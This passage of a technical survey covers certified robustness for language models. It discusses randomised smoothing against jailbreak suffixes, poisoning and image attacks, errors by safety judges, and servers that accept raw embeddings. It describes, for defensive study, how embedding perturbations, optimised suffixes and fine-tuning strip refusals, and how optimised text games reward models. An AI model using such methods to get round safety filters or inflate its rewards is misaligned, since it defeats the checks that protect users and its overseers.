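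| Change | Random noise | What the radius limits | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Synonyms, with closer ones more likely | Sum of the ranks of the chosen synonyms | 89.6% | 78.8% |
| Reordering | Shuffling within groups of words | Total number of places the words move | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Insertion | Shuffling the whole text, plus Gaussian noise | ℓ2 length of the change in embeddings | 90.8% | 84.0% |
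| Deletion | Shuffling the whole text, plus random deletion | Number of deleted words | 91.4% | 89.2% |

For substitution, replacing a word with its closest synonym uses 1 unit of the budget, and replacing it with its fourth-closest uses 4. At the highest noise level, a two-way classifier with p = 0.99 has a radius of about 196, which covers replacing every word in a 50-word text with any of its three closest synonyms. For reordering, moving the 50th word to the front uses 98 units, because that word moves 49 places and 49 others each move one. For insertion, each new word's vector replaces a zero vector, so the size of the change is the length of the new vector. A Gaussian radius of 1.16 covers one inserted vector of length 1 but not two.

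When the noise shuffles the whole text, every reordering leads to the same distribution of shuffled texts, so the smoothed classifier can't depend on word order. This makes certificates against reordering easy to obtain, but the classifier also can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Accuracy on film reviews hardly drops, mainly because they can be classified largely without word order. The classifiers that Text-CRS certifies against insertion and deletion also ignore word order.

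Zhang, Hong and colleagues give no radius for the accuracies in the table, so some of the certificates they count may be too small to cover a change to even one word. In another test, on texts that had fooled an ordinary classifier, they report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over five attacks, "a 64% improvement" on earlier methods. They get that improvement by scoring SAFER as zero on the four attacks it can't certify against. Text-CRS did extend certificates to more kinds of edit in 2023, but on the synonym attack, which both methods can certify against, it was only slightly better, averaging 88.0% to SAFER's 86.5%.

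### Counting tokens and distances together

A certificate based on masking treats replacing a token with a near neighbour the same as replacing it with the farthest token in the vocabulary. A Gaussian certificate limits only the total distance the embeddings move, so a single large change can use up the limit. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* describes a 2026 method for generative language models that uses both kinds of noise. The method selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its perturbation set limits both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move.

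Suppose an attacker replaces 3 of 20 tokens, moving each one's embedding by 1.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 gives no certificate, because one such move exceeds the certified radius. Showing the classifier 4 random tokens also gives no certificate, because this covers at most two replacements.

The two kinds of noise can be combined by giving the classifier 4 random tokens with Gaussian noise added. In 49% of samples, none of the 4 is a replaced token, so the classifier's answers don't change. Most of the other samples contain just one replaced token, and the shift is 1.5 instead of the 2.6 for all three. If p is still 0.99, even the worst possible classifier gives the right answer in about 14% of the samples that contain a replaced token. The total is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.14 = 0.56, which is enough for a certificate. In practice, p would probably be lower than with either kind of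 noise alone, since the classifier gets only part of the text, with noise added.

Many jailbreaks add a suffix instead of replacing tokens, which changes the length of the sequence. Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing adds a fixed number of dummy tokens to the end of the prompt and treats a suffix as a replacement for them. With 10 dummy tokens, for example, a 6-token suffix counts as 6 replacements. The certificate can cover a suffix with any content, as long as it has no more tokens than the dummy tokens it replaces. It must therefore allow for the distance from the dummy token to the farthest token in the vocabulary, so counting distances probably helps less against arbitrary suffixes than against small edits.

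Padding can also change what a radius means. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies noise to everything after a fixed opening, because the defender doesn't know where an attacker's suffix begins. For its two kinds of token noise, the radius counts token substitutions within this padded region, so a radius of 3 doesn't mean that the certificate covers every 3-token suffix.

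### Text combined with an image

Delattre and colleagues consider inputs with a discrete part and a continuous part. In their main experiments these are a text prompt and an image, but their theorem applies to any continuous vector. The perturbation set for a pair (x₁, x₂) contains every pair (x₁′, x₂′) such that

- x₁′ is the prompt x₁ with at most d tokens appended;
- the image x₂′ differs from x₂ by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm.

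Another version of the certificate allows up to d replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt instead of a suffix.

Certifying the text and the image separately doesn't certify the classifier against changes to both. Suppose p is 0.99, and the text change can alter at most 30% of the answers. The classifier is still right at least 69% of the time after the text change alone, and at least 70% of the time after an image change of length 1.8σ alone. But if the image change follows the text change, the Gaussian formula has to start from 69%, and it guarantees only 10%. Text-CRS can combine its radii for word order and embeddings because shuffling the whole text makes any reordering harmless.

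Delattre and colleagues instead find the worst case for both changes together. For each possible noisy text z, let γ(z) be its probability under the altered prompt divided by its probability under the original. For an image change of length ε, they define

a(z) = ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) · (log t − log γ(z))

and choose t so that Φ(a(z)), averaged over noisy versions of the original text, equals p. The guaranteed probability after the attack is then the average of Φ(a(z) − ε/σ) over noisy versions of the altered text. If the text hasn't changed, γ(z) is always 1 and the result is the ordinary Gaussian certificate.

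The method for protecting text and images together was tested on LLaVA-Guard, which classifies combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The test used 400 examples built from a set of hateful memes, in which the text and the image each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. The noise replaced tokens in the suffix region with random ones and perturbed the image. For the 100 examples where at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average certified suffix length was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for a method that protects only the text. The average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for protecting only the image.

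These averages exclude three quarters of the examples. When the attacker could append three tokens and change the image by 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. Almost no examples were certified against five or more appended tokens. The average certified number of tokens replaced anywhere in the prompt was only 0.33, compared with 1.02 when protecting only the text.

The radii also depend heavily on the decision rule. The smoothed classifier reports "unsafe" if the probability of that label under noise exceeds τ = 0.0046%, so the certificate no longer rests on a majority vote. For an image alone, the radius becomes

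σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 1, an input has a radius of 3.9 if half of its noisy copies get the label "unsafe", but under a majority vote its radius would be 0. An average radius near 4 is therefore mostly due to the low threshold.

The low threshold also makes it hard to clear a harmless input. If none of 10,000 noisy copies gets the label "unsafe", the 99% upper confidence bound on that label's probability is still 0.046%, ten times τ. The certificates cover only inputs that the filter already reports as unsafe, so they don't limit how often it blocks harmless ones. Delattre and colleagues note that smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, mainly because of the noise in the text.

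Attacks on 20 examples also produced no violation of the certificates. But the attacks estimated probabilities from 1,000 samples, far too few to tell whether the probability of "safe" exceeded the required 99.995%.

Computing all the certificates for one input takes about 500 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and almost all of that time is spent running LLaVA-Guard. A faster version takes 44 seconds, which is still slow for a filter that has to check every message, and it lowers the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

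### Embedding noise without a proof

A developer can also add noise to embeddings without computing a certificate. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a defence called RESTA, which adds noise to a prompt's embeddings and combines the results as the model generates each token. In the paper's experiments, RESTA made jailbreaks less successful while the model remained useful. The paper describes this as an "initial proof-of-concept".

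Successful jailbreaks may depend on a precise arrangement of vectors that noise disturbs, while an ordinary request can tolerate some imprecision. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. They disrupt a prompt's embeddings so that the model's own safeguards respond to a jailbreak that had bypassed them.

Neither method shows that every prompt within some distance is safe. To get a certificate from answers generated under noise, a developer would first need a rule that sorts whole answers into categories such as harmful and harmless, as Seferis, Wu and colleagues propose in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. The developer would then have to sample enough answers to bound the probability of each category.

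Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that random noise on embeddings can itself weaken the refusals of open-weight models. This is consistent with the Gaussian certificate, which guarantees only that the most common answer under noise stays the same nearby. If most noisy copies of a harmful request still lead to a refusal, the smoothed model refuses, though with a smaller certified radius than if they all did. If most lead to a harmful answer, the smoothed model complies, and the certificate guarantees that it also complies with every nearby version of the request. A developer therefore has to check how the model handles harmful requests under the chosen noise, and perhaps train it to refuse under that noise, before smoothing can make it safer.

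## What can be guaranteed about text that a model generates?

A certificate for a film-review classifier guarantees that one label stays the same, but a chat model's answer has no such label because many different texts would be acceptable. "Sorry, I can't help" and "I can't help with that" are equally good refusals, yet a certificate that treats every text as a separate label would count a switch between them as a failure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Noisy copies of a prompt would rarely produce the same text twice, so no text would get the majority that randomised smoothing needs.

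### Why a guarantee for each token isn't enough

A model also uses every token it generates as input for the next one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains how this affects a certificate when an attacker corrupts training data instead of prompts. The defence splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token. An attacker who changes k training examples can corrupt at most k models, and each corrupted model can move one vote from the winning token to its rival. The winner therefore can't change if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

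Suppose 20 models answer a question about cleaning a kitchen counter. For the first word, 12 predict "Use" and 8 predict "Mix". This lead of 4 certifies the word against one changed example. After "Use", all 20 predict "water", and the lead of 20 certifies that word against nine changes.

The second word is certified against nine changes only if the first word is still "Use". An attacker might need only three changes to alter the second word, rather than ten, because three are enough to make the first word "Mix", and after "Mix" the models might vote for "bleach".

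The guarantee for both words together covers only one change. With one change, the first word stays "Use", so the assumption behind the second certificate holds and the second word stays "water". For an answer of L tokens, the certified radius is

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_L),

where each rᵢ is the radius for token i when the earlier tokens are the original ones. Adding tokens can lower this minimum but never raise it.

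The same reasoning applies when an attacker perturbs the embeddings of a prompt. The estimates for GPT-2 small in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* covered the next token for 92% of inputs at the smaller radius. If each token independently had a 92% chance of being certified, about 19% of 20-token continuations would be certified at every token.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that an attack changes no tokens, which matters when the text gives a quantity in a chemistry procedure. Validity means that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text. If an attack makes cleaning instructions begin with "To" instead of "You", the output is not stable, but it is harmful only if it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

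The table gives their results for OLMo-1B, a small open model, with 20 copies aligned on separate parts of a human-preference dataset. The harmful text is a reply from that dataset that people marked as helpful but that may be unsafe.

| Training examples the attacker may change | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token certified not to change | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Average number of opening tokens certified not to change | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
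| First token of the harmful text ruled out | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Average number of tokens for which the harmful text is ruled out | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

A different voting rule raised the stable opening to about 8 tokens, but only against a single changed example. Validity lasts longer than stability because the attacker has to make one particular token win the vote, while any other token winning would break stability. However, each validity certificate rules out only one exact string, so a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

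Guarantees are much easier when the output comes from a short list. In another test, 500 models voted on which of 150 software tools to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the system call a different tool, close to the method's maximum of about 250. These certificates also apply to wrong choices, and the system called the right tool in only 67% of tests. Ghitu and Wicker say their guarantees don't cover attacks through the prompt.

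Chat models usually pick their tokens at random, and a certificate for the greedy answer, which always uses the most likely token, wouldn't cover these sampled answers. For each hostile prompt, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares the greedy answer with eight randomly sampled ones. The more heavily safety-tuned models rarely gave a harmful greedy answer, but for many prompts with a safe greedy answer, at least one of the eight samples was harmful.

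### Three things one could certify

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes three ways to get a guarantee against jailbreaks without fixing every token. Each applies randomised smoothing to the prompt's tokens but measures something different on the noisy copies.

A developer can certify a detector, a separate classifier that reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. The certificate shows that an attacker can't get a blocked prompt through by changing up to d tokens. It doesn't cover harmful prompts that the detector misses in their original form, or what the chat model writes when a prompt gets through.

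Another option is to certify that the answer doesn't begin with "sure", the opening that many jailbreaks are designed to produce. The probability of "sure" must stay below 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The most likely token has at least this probability, so a model that always picks the most likely token would then never begin with "sure". But an attacker can aim for a different opening, and a model can also comply after an opening that sounds like a refusal.

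The most ambitious certificates cover the whole answer. A judge labels the answer to each noisy copy of the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe answer after an attack. This bound applies however the answer is worded, but it depends on the judge labeling answers correctly.

The detector is the only practical target of the three, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β, and an attacker changes d tokens. As with the masking certificate described earlier, the proof can rely only on the copies in which the noise hides all d changed tokens, and these make up a share β^d of the total. So even if every noisy copy of the original prompt gives the right result, only a share β^d is guaranteed to do so after the attack. With β = 0.1, this is 10% for one changed token and 1% for two.

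A guarantee of 1% can be enough for a detector, because the developer can block any prompt if 1% of its noisy copies look harmful, but a guarantee that at least 1% of answers are safe is useless. Ruling out "sure" with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take a guarantee above 99.997%. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gives a better bound in theory, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. The paper acknowledges that this method may not yield a practical bound for whole answers, and its experiments certify only detectors.

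### Bounds from both sides

The same paper measures how badly existing defences can fail. Its attack improves on GCG by ensuring that the model processes the same tokens when the attacker computes the loss as when the model generates its answer. Small differences in these tokens had caused earlier attacks to fail, which made defences look stronger than they were.

The researchers appended 20 optimised tokens to harmful requests for Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, models from 2023 and 2024. They tested a filter for improbable text and three defences that add protective text to the prompt, all of which are deterministic (they use no random noise). When the attacker had full access to the model and the defence, robustness fell to 0% in every case but one, where it fell to 2%. These defences don't retrain the model, so the result doesn't cover the adversarially trained models described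 earlier. The defences held up reasonably well against attackers without such access, and the researchers still call them the most practical available.

Defences that add random noise seemed far stronger, with 62% to 88% robustness under the same attack. The paper argues that these figures are much too high, because the noise disrupts the attacker's search without removing the weaknesses. A detector can't be robust to every 20-token suffix, since a suffix such as "do not answer this question" can make a harmful request harmless.

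A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well anyone searches for attacks. According to the paper's abstract, a smoothed detector based on GPT-4o tolerates, on average, any change to 2.02 tokens or any added suffix of 6.41 tokens. But the results table lists the suffix figure under Llama 3 8B.

For changed tokens, the average certified radius is close to its ceiling, which the researchers estimate would be 2.12 if a person judged the noisy copies. A much larger radius would be undesirable, because changing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". The researchers report that results fall further below human performance on datasets with longer requests.

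For suffixes, the radius of 6.41 tokens is well short of the 20 tokens that attackers commonly use. More noise increases the radius. Hiding or replacing half of the tokens instead of a quarter raises it to 11.47. In the extreme case, the detector ignores everything after the start of the prompt, so the radius is infinite, but it also misses a harmful request that comes later in the text.

The suffix certificates also depend on a very low threshold for blocking. With a quarter of the tokens hidden, the average radius was 6.57, so some prompts must have a radius of at least 7. By the formula above, this requires a threshold of at most 0.25⁷, or about 0.006%, which is close to the one Delattre and colleagues used for LLaVA-Guard. At that threshold, a false alarm on one in 16,000 noisy copies is enough to block a harmless prompt. The researchers report no false alarms on ordinary requests from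 several standard datasets, which they achieved by instructing the detector to be very reluctant to call a prompt harmful.

### Who judges the answer?

Seferis and colleagues certify verdicts on whole answers from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They add Gaussian noise to an image, keep the question fixed, and let LLaVA 1.6 answer. A second model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, then labels the answer harmful or harmless. Because there are only two labels, the Gaussian certificate applies to the two models together. If the majority verdict is "harmless", no change to the image within the certified radius can reverse it.

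This works where the token-based bound fails, partly because the attacker can make only a small change to the image. But at the edge of the radius, nearly half of the answers under noise could still be harmful, so a user who receives a single answer is much less protected than the word "certified" suggests.

The certificate is also about the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the judge calls harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate ε in both directions, so that

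q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and therefore p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If the share of answers that the judge calls harmless, q, is 60% and the judge's error rate, ε, is 0.3, the true share is 75%. The paper proves that the true share is at least q whenever q is above one half and ε is below one half. It concludes that a developer can use the judge's count without knowing the judge's error rate.

This conclusion fails if the errors go mainly in one direction. Suppose the judge misses 30% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one. Then q = p + 0.3(1 − p), and if q is again 60%, the true share of harmless answers, p, is only 43%. The system then certifies the verdict "harmless" even though most of the answers are harmful. A judge that recognises refusals easily but overlooks disguised harm would make this kind of error.

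Judges' errors appear to be uneven across topics. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models as safety judges and found that rewrites could reverse their verdicts. Gemini-Flash was fragile across all kinds of risk, while GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive on operational and ethical risks, and Claude-Haiku on privacy and operational risks. A judge's error rate on the topic of a particular request may therefore be much higher than its average over many topics.

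One remedy is to have people label the answers, since the smoothing theorem applies to any way of labelling them. The annotators would need to read only a random sample of the answers to noisy copies of the original input, not answers to attacked inputs. If all 100 answers in such a sample were harmless, the true share of harmless answers would be at least 93%, with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the noise level Seferis and colleagues used, the certified radius would be about 0.75. Labelling by hand is practical for a fixed set of test inputs but not for every message a chatbot receives.

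Seferis and colleagues also propose a version without fixed labels, in which the judge groups answers with the same meaning and the system returns one from the largest group. The judge compares each new answer with those already collected, so an answer's group can depend on which answers came first. The proof makes the stronger assumption that every answer is an independent vote for one of two fixed meanings.

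In tests by Seferis and colleagues, sampling 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre chips, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer, and gave about half the radius of 10,000 copies. One harmful question got no certificate because the model mostly complied under noise. The certificates don't cover an attacker who rewords the question. Seferis and colleagues suggest that adding Gaussian noise to the text's embeddings could extend the method to rewording, but they didn't test this.

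### Training a model to refuse under noise

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, from February 2026, covers changes to the text. Its method hides random tokens of the user's message and takes a majority vote on whether the model refuses or complies. Ordinary models handle missing words poorly, so the method first fine-tunes Llama 3 8B to respond correctly when it sees only part of a message.

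The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the chat template around the message, which is reasonable for a hosted service but not when the attacker runs the model. The method also reduces the answer to "refuse" or "comply", so it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model writes when it complies. The paper's threat model includes inserted and deleted tokens, but the proof compares messages position by position and covers only replacements.

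The published radii are also wrong. Let p be the share of noisy copies that lead to a refusal, and ρ the probability that the noise hides every changed token. The proof shows that the majority can't change if p is above 1.5 − ρ, but the theorem requires only that p be above 1 − ρ. In the recommended setting, the model receives 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The proof then requires p to be above 1.2, but p can't exceed 1, so it can't certify even one changed token.

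The paper reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens in this setting, but even the weaker condition allows at most 7 changed tokens with the paper's 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. Another table in the paper gives a median radius of 8. If the model receives only 10% of the tokens, the condition in the proof allows up to 6 changes, while the paper reports 28. Accuracy on a general knowledge test drops to 34.2% at that setting.

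The method also reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% in direct attacks on the model. This result doesn't depend on the formula, so training a model to refuse under noise may still be useful as an empirical defence.

### Limiting what a model may talk about

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider models built for a single task, such as customer support. They certify an upper bound on the probability that such a model generates text outside its intended domain, which is a narrower question than whether the text is harmful. This adversarial bound is meant to hold against hostile prompts. They report that the bounds are tight across several datasets and that the method causes few extra refusals.

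This guarantee covers the generated text itself, and it suits a company whose support chatbot has no reason to write about explosives. It doesn't help with harmful text inside the chatbot's domain, such as a pharmacy's chatbot recommending ten tablets instead of two.

### How often, instead of whether

For a general chatbot, some prompt will almost always produce a bad answer, so a certificate that none exists would be false. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, instead bound how often bad answers occur when prompts come from a stated random distribution. Their method, LLMCert-B, looks for bias between groups of people. It works in four steps:

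1. Write a set of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, such as women in one and men in another.
2. Draw a random prefix and add it to every prompt in the set.
3. Send the prompts to the model separately, and let a bias detector decide whether the answers treat the groups differently.
4. Repeat with new prefixes, count the unbiased results, and compute a confidence interval for their true share.

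Each prefix is a sequence of random tokens, a random mixture of known jailbreaks, or a known jailbreak with randomly perturbed embeddings. The first two kinds only require sending prompts, so they also work for closed models. The third requires a model that accepts vectors as input.

If 300 random prefixes produce no biased answers, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bias runs from 0 to about 1.2%. This interval applies to all prefixes the distribution can produce, including untested ones, whereas an ordinary benchmark score describes only the prompts in the benchmark. A million such prompts could still produce up to about 12,000 biased answers.

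The interval also doesn't rule out a prefix that produces bias every time. An attacker with access to gradients optimises prefixes rather than drawing them at random, and in embedding space a random perturbation is far weaker than an optimised one of the same length. A model can therefore do very well in this test and still fail against such an attacker.

Randomised smoothing also counts answers under random noise, but it turns the count into a guarantee for every nearby input. The interval from LLMCert-B applies only to the distribution that the prefixes came from.

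Chaudhary and colleagues found that mixtures of jailbreaks and perturbed embeddings easily brought out bias in leading models of the time, and that larger models weren't consistently fairer. The result depends on the bias detector, which the user chooses. According to *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for statistical certificates, earlier work used a BERT-based classifier as the judge. If this classifier misses subtle stereotypes, more samples will make the estimate of bias more precise but won't correct the error.

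Statistical certificates can also show that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) computes strict bounds on a model's risk for each prompt and estimates the share of risky prompts from a sample of 300. It counts a prompt as risky only when the bounds prove it is, so undecided prompts can't inflate the estimate. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the hostile contexts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models.

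Random sampling is better suited to settings without an attacker. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance when the format or wording of a prompt varies at random, "up to a failure ratio". This kind of guarantee is useful to a developer who wants to know whether ordinary variations between users will change the results, provided that the random changes resemble the ones users make.

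A low rate of bad answers doesn't limit how bad they are. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) certifies an error rate by letting a system withhold doubtful answers. In a test on 100 biomedical examples where the model was confident but wrong and could have caused serious harm, the method blocked 96% of the errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that result, because it counts all errors equally, whether a harmless slip or a fatal dose.

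## Who can give a model embeddings instead of words?

Most people who use a language model can only type text, so every vector they feed into the network is a row of the embedding matrix. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that closed models usually accept only natural language through their interfaces. An attacker who wants to perturb embeddings must bypass the tokeniser and usually needs the target model's parameters, because each model has its own embedding space and a perturbation made for one can't be used directly on another.

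### Running the model yourself

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the tokeniser and give it embeddings directly on their own machine. This is the most realistic route because it needs only suitable hardware, not anyone else's cooperation.

The people harmed see only the text that the model produces, not the vectors. Schwinn and colleagues give examples such as instructions for malicious software, misinformation, and bots that reply to real people on social media. The danger grows as downloadable models become more capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

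### Sending vectors to a server

Some servers also accept embeddings from their users. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, lets a request contain vectors in place of text, and these don't have to match any token, according to its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. In the plain completion interface, the caller supplies vectors for the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. In the chat interface, the server adds the chat template, and the caller can mix vectors with text in any message.

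The operator has to switch this option on. The documentation says to enable it only "for trusted users" because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks.

NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, the US government's record of a security flaw published in November 2025, states that vLLM didn't check submitted embeddings well enough when it loaded them into memory. A malicious file could crash the server and might also let an attacker run code on it. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and states that anyone with access to the interface could exploit the flaw.

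This flaw is sometimes relevant to discussions of embedding attacks because it shows that servers accept vectors from outside. But it concerns how the software reads a file, and exploiting it doesn't involve the model's answers, so it isn't evidence that anyone has jailbroken a model through a server.

Fixing the flaw took several attempts. NVD lists it as patched in version 0.11.1, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), that version only switched prompt embeddings off by default, and servers that used them could still crash until version 0.13.0. NixOS's *vLLM* entry describes a later bypass of the new check, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes another crash that affected some models. The developers clearly still maintain the option, but these records don't show how many operators use it.

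Operators have ordinary reasons to let a model accept embeddings. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* lists privacy, because a company can convert sensitive text before sending it, and speed, because it can store embeddings it uses often. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions vectors from another system, such as an image encoder. In NVIDIA's design, a separate program between the user and the server converts text into embeddings. This program also accepts embeddings directly from users. If it accepted only text, they couldn't choose their own vectors.

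A server could prevent users from submitting arbitrary embeddings by rejecting every vector that doesn't match a row of the embedding matrix. That would also block the output of image encoders and any embeddings altered for privacy. Unaltered token embeddings offer little privacy, because anyone with the embedding matrix can look up the tokens.

An attacker who only wants harmful text gains little from a server that runs a public model, because they could run the same model themselves. A server is more useful to an attacker if it runs a privately trained model, gives the model access to tools or confidential data, or has enough computing power for a model the attacker couldn't run. A filter that checks prompts as text also couldn't check embeddings, although a filter on the answers would still work.

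### Images and sound

Many chat services accept images. An encoder turns an image's pixels into a sequence of embeddings, which the language model processes together with those of the text. A user can therefore influence continuous vectors by uploading an image, but only indirectly, because the vectors must be ones the encoder produces from some image. Schwinn and colleagues make the same point about audio.

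Some newer systems replace each vector from the image encoder with the nearest entry in a fixed table, much as discretisation replaces an adversarial embedding with a token. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to an image can still defeat these systems, even though the same step makes most embedding attacks on text fail. Changing each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 reduced the average accuracy of classifiers built on one such system, UniTok, from 84.1% to 0% across three image datasets.

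The attack still works because the attacker changes the image before the replacement step. A small change in the pixels can make a different table entry the nearest to the encoder's vector, and the language model then receives exactly that entry. With text, the attacker finds a vector between tokens, but the replacement step then discards it.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also made a language model give an image a caption they had chosen, by altering the image until its table entries resembled those of another image. This required access to the image tokeniser but not to the language model, so a closed model that uses a public image tokeniser could be attacked this way. Adversarial training of the tokeniser raised UniTok's average accuracy under the same small changes from 0% to 65.1%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 77.8%.

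A server can also accept ready-made image embeddings, which need not come from any image. According to OSV (2026), vLLM accepts them, and an operator can block them by banning all inputs other than text, but then a model built to handle images can't receive any.

*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another route, in which someone distributes a tampered model file that changes embeddings at runtime but leaves the model's weights and the user's text unchanged.

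### Four uses of the same threat model

Researchers also perturb embeddings when no attacker could. An auditor may want to know what a model can still do, a developer may need adversarial training examples that take little compute to produce, and a verifier may need a region that is easy to pass through a network. Whether an experiment is realistic can therefore depend on its purpose.

| Use | Access assumed | Suitable size of perturbation | What success shows | What failure shows |
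|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The attacker has the weights, or a server that accepts vectors | No limit, provided the output is useful | The attacker can get the harmful output | This search failed, but another might work |
| Worst-case audit | The auditor has the weights, even if users can only type | No limit, or a series of increasing limits | The model can still produce the behaviour, unless the vector itself supplied it | Weak evidence that the behaviour is gone |
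| Stand-in for text attacks in training | The developer has the weights, and the attacker types text | Small enough to preserve the request, and chosen by testing on text attacks | The developer has a useful training example | The model resists these vectors, but may not resist text |
| Verification | The verifier has the weights, and the attacker usually changes words | Large enough to contain the permitted wordings | A proof covers every wording in the region | The bounds may be loose, or the failing vector may match no text |

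In the last row, success means finding a proof. In the other rows, it means finding a harmful vector.

The criticism that no user could submit these vectors is strongest against research that presents an attack as a real threat. It is weaker against the other three uses, which don't depend on users being able to submit vectors.

### Do continuous inputs occur in practice?

Schwinn and colleagues argue that embedding attacks are a distinct danger for open-weight models because attackers can run these models themselves and give them any vector as input. They say this removes the model's refusals quickly enough to produce harmful text in large amounts. Critics could deny that anyone supplies such vectors, or accept that attackers do but deny that the danger is distinct.

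Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) take the first position in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a written solution and which developers use to train other models to reason. They first added one optimised vector to flawed solutions of maths problems, which substantially raised the scores that Skywork-1.5B, a small reward model, gave them. They then turned to real tokens because continuous embeddings "do not appear in real-world settings."

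This is right in their setting, because a model in training produces tokens and the reward model reads those tokens, so neither can introduce a vector between them. The models that Tiwari and colleagues trained on these scores still learned to earn more than 0.9 out of 1 using only ordinary text, while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

Their results also show why a successful vector shouldn't replace a test with tokens. On Skywork-1.5B, 100 optimised tokens raised the average score for new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the best score on the problems used for the search was only 0.352, up from 0.287, and on a Qwen reward model the search lowered the score. They report the single-vector test only for the smallest model, so it isn't clear whether vectors would have worked where tokens did not.

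People who run open-weight models can supply any vectors they like, and vLLM has a documented option for sending them to a server. The claim that users cannot supply embeddings is therefore false in general, but it holds for systems that accept only text, which include most chat services when no one uploads an image or a recording.

### Does fine-tuning make embedding attacks redundant?

The other objection is that even if attackers have the weights, they could fine-tune the model instead. Hossain and colleagues provide strong support for this. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning and attacks on embeddings, using 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the answers complied with harmful requests. To exclude attacks that simply broke the model, they counted only settings that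 lowered its score on a knowledge test by at most 10%.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The models included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, one of them with latent adversarial training. The most damaging attack was usually fine-tuning on harmful examples written in the style of jailbreaks. Making a model robust to adversarial embeddings would therefore do little to stop a determined person who has its weights.

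Schwinn and colleagues found that embedding attacks need less computation and memory than fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also takes little computation. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 16 steps of fine-tuning or fewer could undo the best methods for removing knowledge from a model. The lower memory use of embedding attacks might let a few more people attack a given model on the hardware they own, but saving some computing time makes little difference to anyone who can already fine-tune it.

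Unlike fine-tuning, an embedding attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. This difference matters on a server, where a user who can submit vectors usually can't alter the model that everyone shares. Fine-tuning isn't an option for that user, so the embedding attack is a distinct danger. The difference doesn't matter on the attacker's own machine, where nobody checks the weights. The practical risk therefore depends on how many servers accept vectors from people their operators shouldn't trust.

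### Is the attack useful as an audit?

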